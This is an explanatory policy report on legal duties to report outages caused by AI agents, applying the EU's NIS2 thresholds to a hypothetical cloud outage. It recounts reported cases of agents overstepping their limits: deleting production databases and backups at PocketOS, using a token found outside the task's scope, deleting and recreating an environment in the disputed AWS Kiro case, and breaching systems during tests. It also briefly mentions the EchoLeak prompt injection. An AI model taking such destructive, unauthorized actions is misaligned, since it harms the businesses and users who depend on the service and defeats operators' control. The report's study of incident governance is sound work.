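# Mandatory Reporting of Outages Caused by AI Agents in Critical Digital Infrastructure

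## Agents, outages and the purpose of incident reporting

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong in a service that others depend on. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear operators have had this duty for decades, and many banks, telecom companies and cloud providers have it too. Most of these rules date from a time when only engineers and their scripts changed live computer systems.

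AI agents now make some of those changes. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in other systems, such as running commands or changing settings, with little or no human approval of each step. An outage is agent-caused if the loss or degradation of service would not have happened, or would have been clearly smaller, without an agent's action. After such an outage, the company has to work out whether the law requires a report and, if so, to which authority and how fast. Legislators have to decide whether these outages need their own reporting rule.

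### What an operations agent does

An agent that maintains infrastructure starts from a task, such as an engineer's request or an automatic alert. It logs in to other systems with credentials (an account or key), and the permissions attached to them limit what it can change. It acts through tools, usually a command line or a programming interface.

Microsoft offers an agent of this kind for its Azure cloud, the Azure SRE Agent, and describes how it handles a typical incident. At 3:47 a.m., high memory use on a production application sets off an alert. The agent finds memory use at 94% and climbing, confirms that nobody has recently deployed new code, and retrieves the record of an earlier incident that a restart resolved. It proposes a restart, an engineer approves, and the agent runs the command. Memory use drops to 42%. A log records the agent's identity, the exact operation, the time,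 the trigger and the result.

Two settings govern how much of this happens without a person. Permissions determine which resources the agent can reach, and the run mode determines whether a person must approve each infrastructure change (review mode) or the agent makes the change and reports afterwards (autonomous mode). Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, but its incident response plans default to autonomous. An agent with write permissions will therefore make changes without approval unless the operator changes the default.

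Unlike a script, which runs the same action every time, an agent chooses its action based on what it finds, so the same symptom can lead to a restart one night and to extra capacity the next. This flexibility is the selling point, but it also means nobody can list in advance the exact commands an agent will run. Broad permissions increase the damage a bad choice can do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) counts excessive tool access among the causes of incidents and mentions an agent with remote access to a user's machine that altered the system until the computer was unusable. Microsoft's product blocks all delete commands for this sort of reason, but that is one vendor's design choice.

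It is hard to say how many agents hold this kind of power over live systems. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but change nothing, and two could change a running system. Neither had been through a controlled comparison in production. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) counts four agent systems with reported production use. One assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year, and another had a reported 7.1% rate of agent-induced errors after more than a year. All of these figures come from the operators that built the agents. Published research probably understates how many agents can change live systems, since customers can switch on write access in commercial products like Microsoft's.

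### The infrastructure and the companies in the chain

Critical digital infrastructure means the cloud, data centre, domain name, telecom and financial IT services on which many other services depend. The domain name system, for example, translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. When it fails, users can't reach websites even if the sites' own servers are working. *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2, is the European Union's general cybersecurity law for such services. It exempts many small companies, but it covers public telecom networks, domain name registries and domain name service providers of any size.

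Failures at this level affect many organizations because a few cloud companies now host a large share of everyone else's systems. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect the spread of AI to leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course.

An agent-caused outage usually involves several companies. The operator runs the affected service and gave the agent its access. The cloud provider rents out the computing, storage or software that operators use to run their services. The AI developer built the model inside the agent. One company can hold more than one of these roles. For example, a cloud provider that runs an agent on its own systems is also the operator.

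Each party involved in an outage knows different things about it. The operator has the command logs and knows which permissions it granted. The developer knows how it trained the model and may have seen the same behaviour at other customers. A downstream customer may know only that its database has stopped responding. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, conclude that no single actor can see all the signs of harm, and they leave open how the actors should share the work of monitoring. NIST, the US standards agency, also lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants.

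### What a duty to report is for

The most urgent purpose of incident reporting is to bring emergency help. An authority that knows a payment system is down can send experts, alert other agencies and prepare for the knock-on effects. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for planning to minimize the damage AI system failures do to critical services. A report for this purpose has to arrive within hours and state what has stopped working and for whom. The reason can be reported later.

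Reports also let an authority warn other companies. If an agent has deleted a live environment at one company, others may already be running the same agent with the same permissions. The warning needs some account of the cause, but a rough one is enough.

Learning from incidents takes longer. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) credits systematic incident monitoring with safety improvements in aviation, nuclear power and health care. Ezell and colleagues describe how aviation investigators sort causes into levels, from a company's organisation and supervision down to the individual unsafe act, which allows them to compare hundreds of events. Such a collection should also include near misses, which are events that could have caused an outage but were stopped in time or did little harm. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*,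 Hoefer (2026) argues that a body of reports can reveal which control failures recur and which safeguards catch them, which no single report can do.

The remaining purpose is accountability. A company that must explain its failures to a regulator has a reason to prevent them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) names this incentive as a goal of reporting, alongside awareness of risk and better information for policymakers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that without reports from companies, which hold information that government lacks, a regulator has little data for judging whether its rules are worth their cost.

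These purposes are hard to serve with a single form. A report filed quickly enough to bring help will contain little about causes, because an account detailed enough to learn from may take weeks. Sidhu and colleagues find no agreement on whether an AI incident report should support a full causal analysis or merely flag events that deserve investigation. This seems to explain much of the disagreement over what a report should contain.

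Reporting is separate from liability, which concerns who must pay or face punishment for the harm. Under the European Union's NIS2 Directive, the mere act of notification does not increase a company's liability, but the facts it reports are not protected. Hoefer points out that a frank account of which safeguard failed, and when the engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety investigator. Companies understand this, so they have a reason to write guarded reports. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, proposes trials of safe harbour arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

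Reporting is also different from public disclosure. A regulator can keep a report confidential, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that confidentiality on the aviation model would make companies that fear for their reputations less reluctant to come forward. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes episodes that show a failure of reporting and a failure of disclosure. After one of its agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. NIS2 separately requires a company to notify, where appropriate, the users whom a serious incident is likely to harm.

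### Duties that follow the effect and duties that follow the cause

Whether an outage caused by an AI agent must be reported depends largely on how the law defines the triggering event. An effect-based duty depends on how much harm an incident did, whatever its cause. The European Union's NIS2 takes this approach, requiring companies to report incidents that significantly affect their services. A cause-based duty applies only to incidents with certain causes, such as an attack or a failure of an AI system.

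*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), gives a clear example of a cause-based definition. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the agencies' term for advanced AI. An SI control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and thereby breaches a limit its operator set on the task or a safeguard meant to keep humans in charge. The definition does not require harm to outsiders. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target.

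Reporting duties confined to attacks and those confined to AI failures both leave gaps. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, so a duty to report only attacks would have missed most of them. A duty to report only AI failures would have an unclear scope. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bank executives and National Security Agency officials told Congress in November 2026 that hurried updates, meant to fix security flaws found by AI models, had caused a run of outages. AI was involved, but nothing in the account indicates that an agent's action took a service down.

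A cause-based duty is also hard to apply in the first hours of an outage, when the operator often does not know the cause and so cannot tell whether it must report. An effect-based duty avoids this problem because lost service is comparatively easy to measure. However, a report can satisfy an effect-based duty without mentioning the agent, and alarming near misses that harm nobody never reach the authority.

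The two approaches are easier to combine in a reporting form than in a reporting trigger. Sidhu and colleagues observe that one database can classify the same incident by both cause and harm, because the two classifications record different things. Conflicting definitions cause more trouble, since a definition determines what companies must do.

### The example outage

A hypothetical outage with fixed numbers provides a common case for comparing laws. A cloud provider runs a managed database service, maintaining the databases in which customers keep their data. An AI operations agent with valid credentials, told to clear a fault, deletes a live environment and rebuilds it. No attacker is involved, and the provider restores the data. One of the provider's customers is a bank, whose clients cannot make payments for part of the outage.

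| | Cloud provider | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Users or clients in total | 400,000 in the EU | 1.5 million |
| With degraded or no service | 16,000 (4%) | 180,000 unable to pay (12%) |
| Duration | 13 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Direct loss | EUR 300,000 | no figure set |

Four months later the provider has a second, similar outage, which affects 3% of users and costs EUR 250,000.

Here the cloud provider is also the operator. The bank is a customer with no say over the agent, but it answers to its own regulator. The 13 hours match the length of a disruption at Amazon Web Services. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) links that disruption to an AI agent, while Amazon attributed it to user error. Because no attacker is involved, the case tests whether duties written for cyberattacks apply. The second outage tests whether a law counts repeated incidents together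 or assesses each one separately.

It is unclear whether this case meets even the voluntary US definition. The deletion looks uninstructed because nobody told the agent to delete anything, but the provider had asked it to clear the fault and had given it credentials that allowed the deletion. The agent overstepped a control only if the provider had set one, explicitly or by implication.

### The possible answers

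Legislators could leave the law as it is. If effect-based duties already bring the example outage to an authority's attention in time, a further rule would mostly add paperwork. The case for this option depends on whether the numbers in the table exceed the existing reporting thresholds.

They could instead keep the existing triggers and add a question about agents to the reports that companies already file. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study that drew on 23 academic and industry experts, supports a similar approach, concluding that many security incidents involving agents will stay hard to understand unless reports record how autonomously the agent acted, what others had delegated to it, what it held in memory and how it interacted with other agents. The study relies on expert judgement about security incidents and did not test a reporting form, but its reasoning also applies to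 outages. An added question would create little extra work, but it would not capture incidents too small to be reportable.

A separate trigger would cover those cases. Australia is moving in this direction. Its government has accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting by AI developers to near misses. Broader reporting would give companies more reports to write and officials more to read.

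Legislators could instead rely on the laws written for AI, several of which already contain reporting duties. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes these duties as narrow in scope and fragmented across jurisdictions. California's law and the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models also place the duty on the AI developer, which may not know that a database service has lost 16,000 of its users.

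## Establishing whether an agent caused the outage

Each of these options, except leaving the law as it is, requires someone to establish that an agent caused the outage. Finding the cause of any outage is slow, and agents make it harder because a destructive command may appear in the logs under an engineer's name, and the agent that issued it may have been working on a task unrelated to the system it broke.

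The best public material for working through the steps comes from PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's production database (the live one that customers depend on) and the backups stored alongside it. The founder, Crane, identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, dates the deletion to 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as Friday 25 April, but that Friday was the 24th. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to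 Tom's Hardware.

### From the command to the cause

Investigators start with the system's record of which account or key authorised a change. At PocketOS it was an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to an online service. According to Cyber Security News, the agent searched the company's code and found the token in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of entire storage volumes. Railway's log would presumably show a valid request made with a PocketOS token, and the entry would look the same whether an agent or an employee had sent the request.

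To tell the two apart, an investigator needs a second record, the agent's own activity log. The investigator can then match the time and content of each command the agent issued against the changes in the affected system. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes these logs as useful partly because they can link an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user. In the example outage, the agent holds valid credentials. If they belong only to the agent, the provider can identify the source immediately, but if the agent was using an engineer's account, the provider has to compare the logs.

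Even good logs can omit relevant facts. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that works through a web browser and leaves only snapshots, which may not reveal whether the agent or its user accepted a setting in an earlier session. They want developers and deployers to log each component of an agent separately, because an agent includes more than its model. The code around the model, or scaffolding, feeds it information and runs its commands. A fault in the scaffolding can hide part of an error message from the model, and the outcome may then look like bad judgement by the model.

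Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and kept none under agreements with some approved customers. The second outage in the example comes four months after the first, so an investigator comparing the two might find no record of what the model did the first time unless the cloud provider had saved its own copy.

After identifying the agent, investigators need to establish what task it was given. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume to get past it. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the event.

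Ezell and colleagues sort the possible explanations into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training or its standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the job, such as an ambiguous request or more access than the job needs. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and the label does not imply a humanlike mind. The PocketOS token gave the agent more access than it needed, which is a contextual factor. The cognitive error is harder to identify. The agent may have misunderstood the situation and treated the live volume as part of the test environment, or it may have identified the volume correctly and made a bad decision to delete it. A July 2026 case looks like a misunderstanding. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that an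 agent running Claude Opus 5 confused a production database with a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

A model's written reasoning can help decide between such readings, though it does not always match the process that produced the action. Admissions after the fact deserve even less weight. The titles of Crane's and Antipov's pieces both refer to an agent accepting the blame, but a confession is new text that the model produces after the damage, not a record of what led to the deletion.

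The investigator also needs to know what approval the rules required and what approval anyone gave. Railway's interface carried out the PocketOS deletion with no confirmation step, so nobody had the chance to refuse. When a person does approve an action, the investigator needs to know exactly what the request said, because an engineer who agrees to "fix the credential problem" has not agreed to wipe a volume. But approval mostly affects who is responsible. Even if an engineer at the cloud provider in the example had approved the exact delete command, the outage would not have happened without the agent's action.

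The remaining question is what would have happened if the agent had not acted. At PocketOS there would have been no outage, since the live database was working and the problem was in the test environment. The example outage is less clear, because the agent was clearing a fault that might have grown into an outage by itself. The provider would have to estimate how serious the fault would have become, perhaps from earlier faults of the same kind. If it would have slowed a few databases for an hour, then the deletion caused most of the 13-hour outage, which counts as agent-caused because it would have been clearly smaller without the agent's action.

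Whether an agent is found to have caused an outage depends heavily on which comparison the investigator uses. The investigator can ask whether the outage would have happened without the agent's action, with everything else unchanged. Alternatively, they can ask whether a person or an ordinary script with the same access could have done the same damage. The two comparisons can give opposite answers for the same event.

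### Starting, enlarging and failing to repair

An agent can start a failure, as at PocketOS, or enlarge one that began elsewhere. Ordinary automation already enlarges failures. When Microsoft 365 failed on 12 November 2026, servers stopped responding and the service automatically redistributed traffic, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026). Shifting load onto struggling servers can bring them down too. An agent that restarts machines or reroutes traffic could do similar harm while following a sensible procedure. To measure the agent's share of the outage, an investigator needs a timeline of how many users had lost service before and after each of its actions.

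Failure to repair is the hardest role to establish, because it may leave no trace in the log. An agent that monitors a fault and does nothing has prolonged the outage only if a person would otherwise have stepped in sooner. Inaction alone also falls outside the definition of an agent-caused outage, which requires an action. An agent that wrongly marks a fault as fixed, or repeatedly restarts a system and interrupts its repair, has acted and can meet the definition. The best-known cases all involve agents that caused damage rather than failed to repair it, possibly because slow repairs get less news coverage.

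One agent can play several roles in the same incident. In the example, the agent started the outage if customers had not yet noticed the original fault, and enlarged it if they had. The agent then rebuilt the environment itself. If an engineer could have restored the data in two hours, some of the remaining eleven hours count as a failure to repair.

### The dispute over Kiro

The most disputed case is the 13-hour disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The example outage takes its length from this case. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. In February 2026, the Financial Times cited four unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that Kiro, an AI coding agent made by AWS, had caused the disruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided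 to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* sets out the sources' account and the company's replies, and Amazon also published a rebuttal.

| | Employees and others, via the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A brief interruption in which the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence |
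| Cause | Engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervening | User error: a misconfigured role gave an engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | No second person had to approve, although AWS would normally require it | Kiro requests authorisation by default |
| Scale | 13 hours; "small but entirely foreseeable" | One service in one of 39 regions worldwide; no customer inquiries |
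| Other cases | At least one more, involving Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same outage, but it does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment. Its argument relies on the second comparison, which replaces the agent with another tool or a person. On the first comparison, the agent's choice and the loose permissions were both necessary, because Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up if either had been absent.

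Amazon is right that software without AI can do this kind of damage. In February 2026 a routine cleanup job at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. Haranas reports that the job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses and disrupted service for six hours. AWS had a far larger outage in October 2025. It lasted 15 hours, and the company blamed a bug in automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

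Still, a person who could have deleted the environment might not have done so. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) doubts that an engineer would scrap and rebuild a system to make a change except in dire circumstances. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates with or without them. Amazon's argument supports fixing the permissions, but it is a weak reason to leave Kiro out of the explanation.

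Both sides have an interest in how the outage is explained. Amazon sells subscriptions to Kiro, and some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, while their managers wanted 80% of developers to use them every week. AWS's internal report on the incident might resolve the matter, but the company never shared it publicly, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes. Outsiders do not know what issue the engineers had asked Kiro to resolve or how serious it was. If the employees' description is accurate, the agent caused the outage, but their description remains unconfirmed.

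The dispute matters because someone has to classify the event, and three categories fit. "Agent failure" would direct attention to the makers of the agent and its model. "Permissions error" points to whoever set up the role. "Human error" suggests a problem with training and supervision, and a version of Amazon's statement quoted by PC Gamer specifies that the "user" was an AWS employee. AWS afterwards required peer review for production access and introduced staff training, safeguards that match the permissions and human error categories.

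If a form allows only one root cause, an operator could honestly enter "human error". The event would then be missing from any count of agent-caused outages, and a duty limited to AI failures might never apply, depending on its legal test of causation (the EU's draft guidance on AI incidents has one). Under Ezell and colleagues' scheme, one incident can have causes in several groups, so an operator could record Kiro's excess permissions as a contextual factor and the decision to delete as a cognitive error.

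Far less is publicly known about the alleged second AWS case. Three employees said that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding assistant, was involved in an outage before the one in December, according to a copy of the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements could both be true if the failure affected only Amazon's internal systems. No date, duration or affected service is public, so this case cannot support any conclusion about how agents fail.

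### Advice that a person carries out

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout, account details and prices (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Users filed more than 22,000 reports with the outage tracker Downdetector. At the time, Amazon attributed the failure to "a software code deployment" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

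The Financial Times then obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note as describing a "trend of incidents" over recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and the later one omitted the reference to AI.

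Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, which Amazon did not identify, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI and that its own systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools.

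If Amazon's description is correct, this was not an agent-caused outage, because a person took the action. The counterfactual test alone would classify it as agent-caused, since the engineer might have done something harmless without the bad advice. Classifying outages by who took the action is reasonable, given that engineers can also get bad advice from colleagues or from the wiki itself. This rule is harder to defend when engineers carry out an agent's suggestions without checking them, because they then have little influence on what happens.

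The case also shows how an accurate explanation can omit AI's role. The immediate cause of an outage can be a faulty deployment that an operator made because of bad advice from an AI tool. If the operator reported only the immediate cause, the regulator would not learn about the tool.

### The outages of November 2026

In the week of 12 November 2026 Americans lost access to email, bank accounts and flights in quick succession, and many people online blamed AI agents. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) collected the organisations' own explanations, none of which involved an agent. JPMorgan Chase cited an internal software bug and United Airlines a technology problem.

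Microsoft's account is the most detailed. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage reached 74 countries and that the company first blamed a defect that had been dormant since July. Microsoft's fuller report of 20 November describes a flaw in Windows that affected a configuration used by its email service. Three conditions exposed the flaw: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

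The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States on 13 November. Instability began spreading to 17 of its 22 en route control centres at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m., according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). On 30 November L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, said that an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre, had caused a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network.

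Even this explanation is not settled. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made one of the installed devices, said its equipment had worked exactly as configured. An unnamed person familiar with the inquiry told The Washington Post that investigators had made no final determination, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The companies still disagreed about the cause two and a half weeks after a major failure, even though no agent was involved, which strengthens the case for effect-based duties.

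AI may have contributed indirectly to some of these events, through the hurried security updates that bank executives and officials described to Congress, but that alone would not mean an agent caused them. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, rejected even the weaker suggestion that AI-written code was to blame, telling Walker that the outages were cascading failures of a kind engineers have seen for decades.

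It is unclear whether the month was unusual. Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports from US users in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But it counted three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with the usual five.

### How common such outages are

Nobody outside the operators knows how often agents cause outages. Public databases rely mostly on press coverage, which can make their records unreliable. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Kiro case, *Incident 1442* (2026), dates from 5 April 2026, almost four months after the event. Its five sources are press articles, a blog post and Amazon's rebuttal. It gives only an approximate date for the event, 15 December. An automatic classifier entered "AI" as the main cause, although the entry's description records Amazon's denial. The entry even lists Cost Explorer, the service that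 went down, as one of the AI systems involved.

Such an entry is useful for finding sources and recording that somebody made an allegation. It cannot establish cause, because the database has no access to command logs, permissions or the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues had the same problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that allowed a malicious email to extract confidential data. They could list likely factors from public advisories but could not determine why the assistant had followed the email's instructions.

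Vendors have produced larger numbers. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it gains when companies worry about them, but its count, if accurate, is strong evidence that the problem extends beyond a few anecdotes. However, damage includes much more than outages. In October 2026, for instance, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). That was a serious loss for the producers, but it did not interrupt a service that others depend on.

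Press-based counts can err in both directions. The Kiro outage became public because employees talked to a newspaper, and companies whose staff stay silent will not appear in any incident database. But an agent that wipes a database is more newsworthy than a script that does the same, so journalists probably cover a larger share of the agent cases they hear about than of the script cases. The net effect of these biases is unknown.

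In documented cases, agents with write access have deleted live systems, and at PocketOS this stopped a service that other businesses relied on. The only case documented in detail at a major cloud provider involved a minor service in a single region, and its cause is disputed. None of these cases shows an agent causing a large outage of critical digital infrastructure, and the biggest cloud failures of 2026 had mostly ordinary causes.

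A count of incidents cannot show whether agents are more dangerous than the engineers and scripts they replace. A fair comparison needs the number of changes each group made to live systems and the share that led to an outage, ideally for changes of similar difficulty. A large cloud provider could calculate this from its own change logs if those logs distinguish an agent from the engineer whose credentials it uses.

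## Testing the outage against the EU's NIS2 rules

NIS2 bases the duty to report on an outage's effects, so a cloud provider can be required to report an outage before anyone knows what caused it. A few of the detailed rules still depend on the cause, and in the example one of them probably determines whether the provider has to report anything.

### Who must report, and what counts as an incident

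NIS2 is an EU directive, so each member state has to put it into national law. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, counts 18 critical sectors under it, including energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Large cloud providers are classed as "essential" entities and medium-sized ones as "important". Both must file the same reports, but authorities can check essential entities at random, while they act against important ones only when they have some sign of a violation.

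A cloud provider answers to the country where it makes most of its cybersecurity risk decisions, even if the customers who lost service are elsewhere. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the member states it serves, and then answers to that country. The bank in the example follows a different law, DORA, which covers IT risk at financial firms.

Under NIS2, an incident is any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of the services that networks and computer systems provide. Availability means that people can use the service, and integrity means that the data is complete and correct. The definition does not require an attacker or any other particular cause.

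The example outage is therefore an incident on two grounds. The agent's deletion left 16,000 users with degraded service or none, and it destroyed data that the provider had to restore. The outage would still be an incident if its cause were disputed, as in the Kiro case.

### The thresholds for a cloud service

Companies have to report only "significant" incidents. Under the directive's general test, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to others. That wording leaves a lot of room for argument. For cloud, data centre, domain name and several other digital services, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets more specific tests with numerical thresholds, and an incident that meets any one of these tests is significant.

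| Test for a cloud service | Threshold | First example outage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete unavailability | More than 30 minutes | Not complete: 96% of users kept normal service |
| Limited availability | More than 5% of the service's EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller, for over an hour | 4% for 13 hours |
| Direct financial loss | More than EUR 500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower | EUR 300,000 |
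| Compromised data | The same share or number of users, with no minimum duration; no minimum number of users if the provider suspects malice | 4%, no attacker |

The rules also include tests for stolen trade secrets, deaths, serious harm to health and malicious access to systems. The outage in the example meets none of these, but it could if one of the 16,000 users were a hospital, because an outage capable of causing a death meets the test regardless of how many users it affects.

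The Commission raised these thresholds for several kinds of provider after consulting on a draft, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity*. One change was the requirement that a cloud service be "completely" unavailable.

### The first outage

Based on its final figures, the first outage meets none of the tests. Five per cent of 400,000 users is 20,000, and the outage fell 4,000 users short of that threshold. The alternative threshold of 1 million users is irrelevant because it exceeds the whole user base.

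The length of the outage does not make it reportable, since any duration over an hour counts the same. In the example outage, users lost about 208,000 hours of normal service (16,000 users for 13 hours). An outage that affected just over 20,000 users for just over an hour would cause about a tenth of that loss, but the provider would have to report it.

Several details could still change the result. One is what counts as a single service, because the regulation has no rule for dividing a provider's products into services. If the provider sold its databases as a separate service in each region, and the agent had taken down an entire region, as reportedly happened to Cost Explorer in the Kiro case, the provider might have to treat that as complete unavailability.

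Another is who counts as a user. The European Commission requires providers to count their contract customers and also the people and companies "associated with business customers" that use the service. The bank's own staff fit that description if they work with the database. Its 1.5 million clients might fit too, since their payments depend on it. Adding them would give 196,000 affected users out of 1.9 million, or about 10%, for at least 2.5 hours, and the provider would have to report the outage. (The clients of its other business customers would then count as well, which could move the percentage either way.)

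The narrower count seems the better reading, because the threshold refers to users of the cloud service, and someone paying a bill through a bank is not normally a user of the bank's database supplier. The figures of 400,000 and 16,000 use that count. But the wording could also support the broader count, so a provider with large business customers would be wise to ask its authority which one applies.

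The financial test's EUR 500,000 limit applies only if the provider's annual turnover is at least EUR 10 million, which the example assumes. With a turnover of EUR 5 million, the limit would be EUR 250,000, and the provider would have to report the first outage.

Direct losses include overtime, replacement equipment, lost revenue, legal and forensic costs, and compensation to customers. They exclude fines, insurance premiums and the cost of improving systems afterwards. The bank's own losses therefore count only to the extent that the provider compensates it. A large claim could push the total over the limit weeks after the outage, and providers have to reclassify an event when new information appears.

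The main practical difficulty is that nobody has final figures during the outage. A provider that cannot calculate how many users an incident has affected must use its estimate of the possible maximum. If engineers knew only that the deleted environment served between 10,000 and 25,000 users, they would have to use 25,000, which is 6.25% and over the threshold.

The financial test also covers losses that an incident is *capable* of causing. Three hours after the deletion, before anyone had checked the backups, the provider might well have seen a risk of permanently losing customers' data, at a cost of more than EUR 500,000. It is unclear whether it could disregard that risk once the backups had worked. A provider's conclusion about whether it has to report may therefore depend on whether it assesses the outage before or after the recovery.

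### Data centres and domain names

The thresholds are stricter for some related services. A data centre operator must report any complete loss of a data centre service, however short, and any limited availability lasting more than an hour, regardless of how many users are affected. If an agent working on a data centre's network had degraded service for 4% of its customers for 13 hours, the operator would have to report it.

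Companies that run domain name services must report a complete failure lasting more than 30 minutes, or an average response time of more than 10 seconds over a period of more than an hour. Registries, which manage whole domains such as .fr, must report any complete failure of the service that answers queries about those domains.

Domain name providers must also report compromised data, except when a misconfiguration causes errors for fewer than 1,000 domain names and no more than 1% of those the provider manages. An agent's mistaken change to a setting would presumably count as a misconfiguration. If the agent wrote wrong records for 400 of 50,000 domains, the exception would apply, but 400 of 20,000 would be 2% and reportable.

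### The second outage and the "same apparent root cause"

The provider's second outage, four months later, affected 3% of users and cost EUR 250,000, so it also fails every test by itself. But the European Commission's rule on recurring incidents treats smaller incidents as one significant incident if they occurred at least twice within six months, have the "same apparent root cause", and together exceed the limit for financial loss.

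The example outages meet the first and last conditions, with combined losses of EUR 550,000. The rule combines only losses, so the 4% and 3% of users affected are not added to make 7%. A provider could therefore have an outage affecting 4% of its users every month and never have to report on the basis of user numbers.

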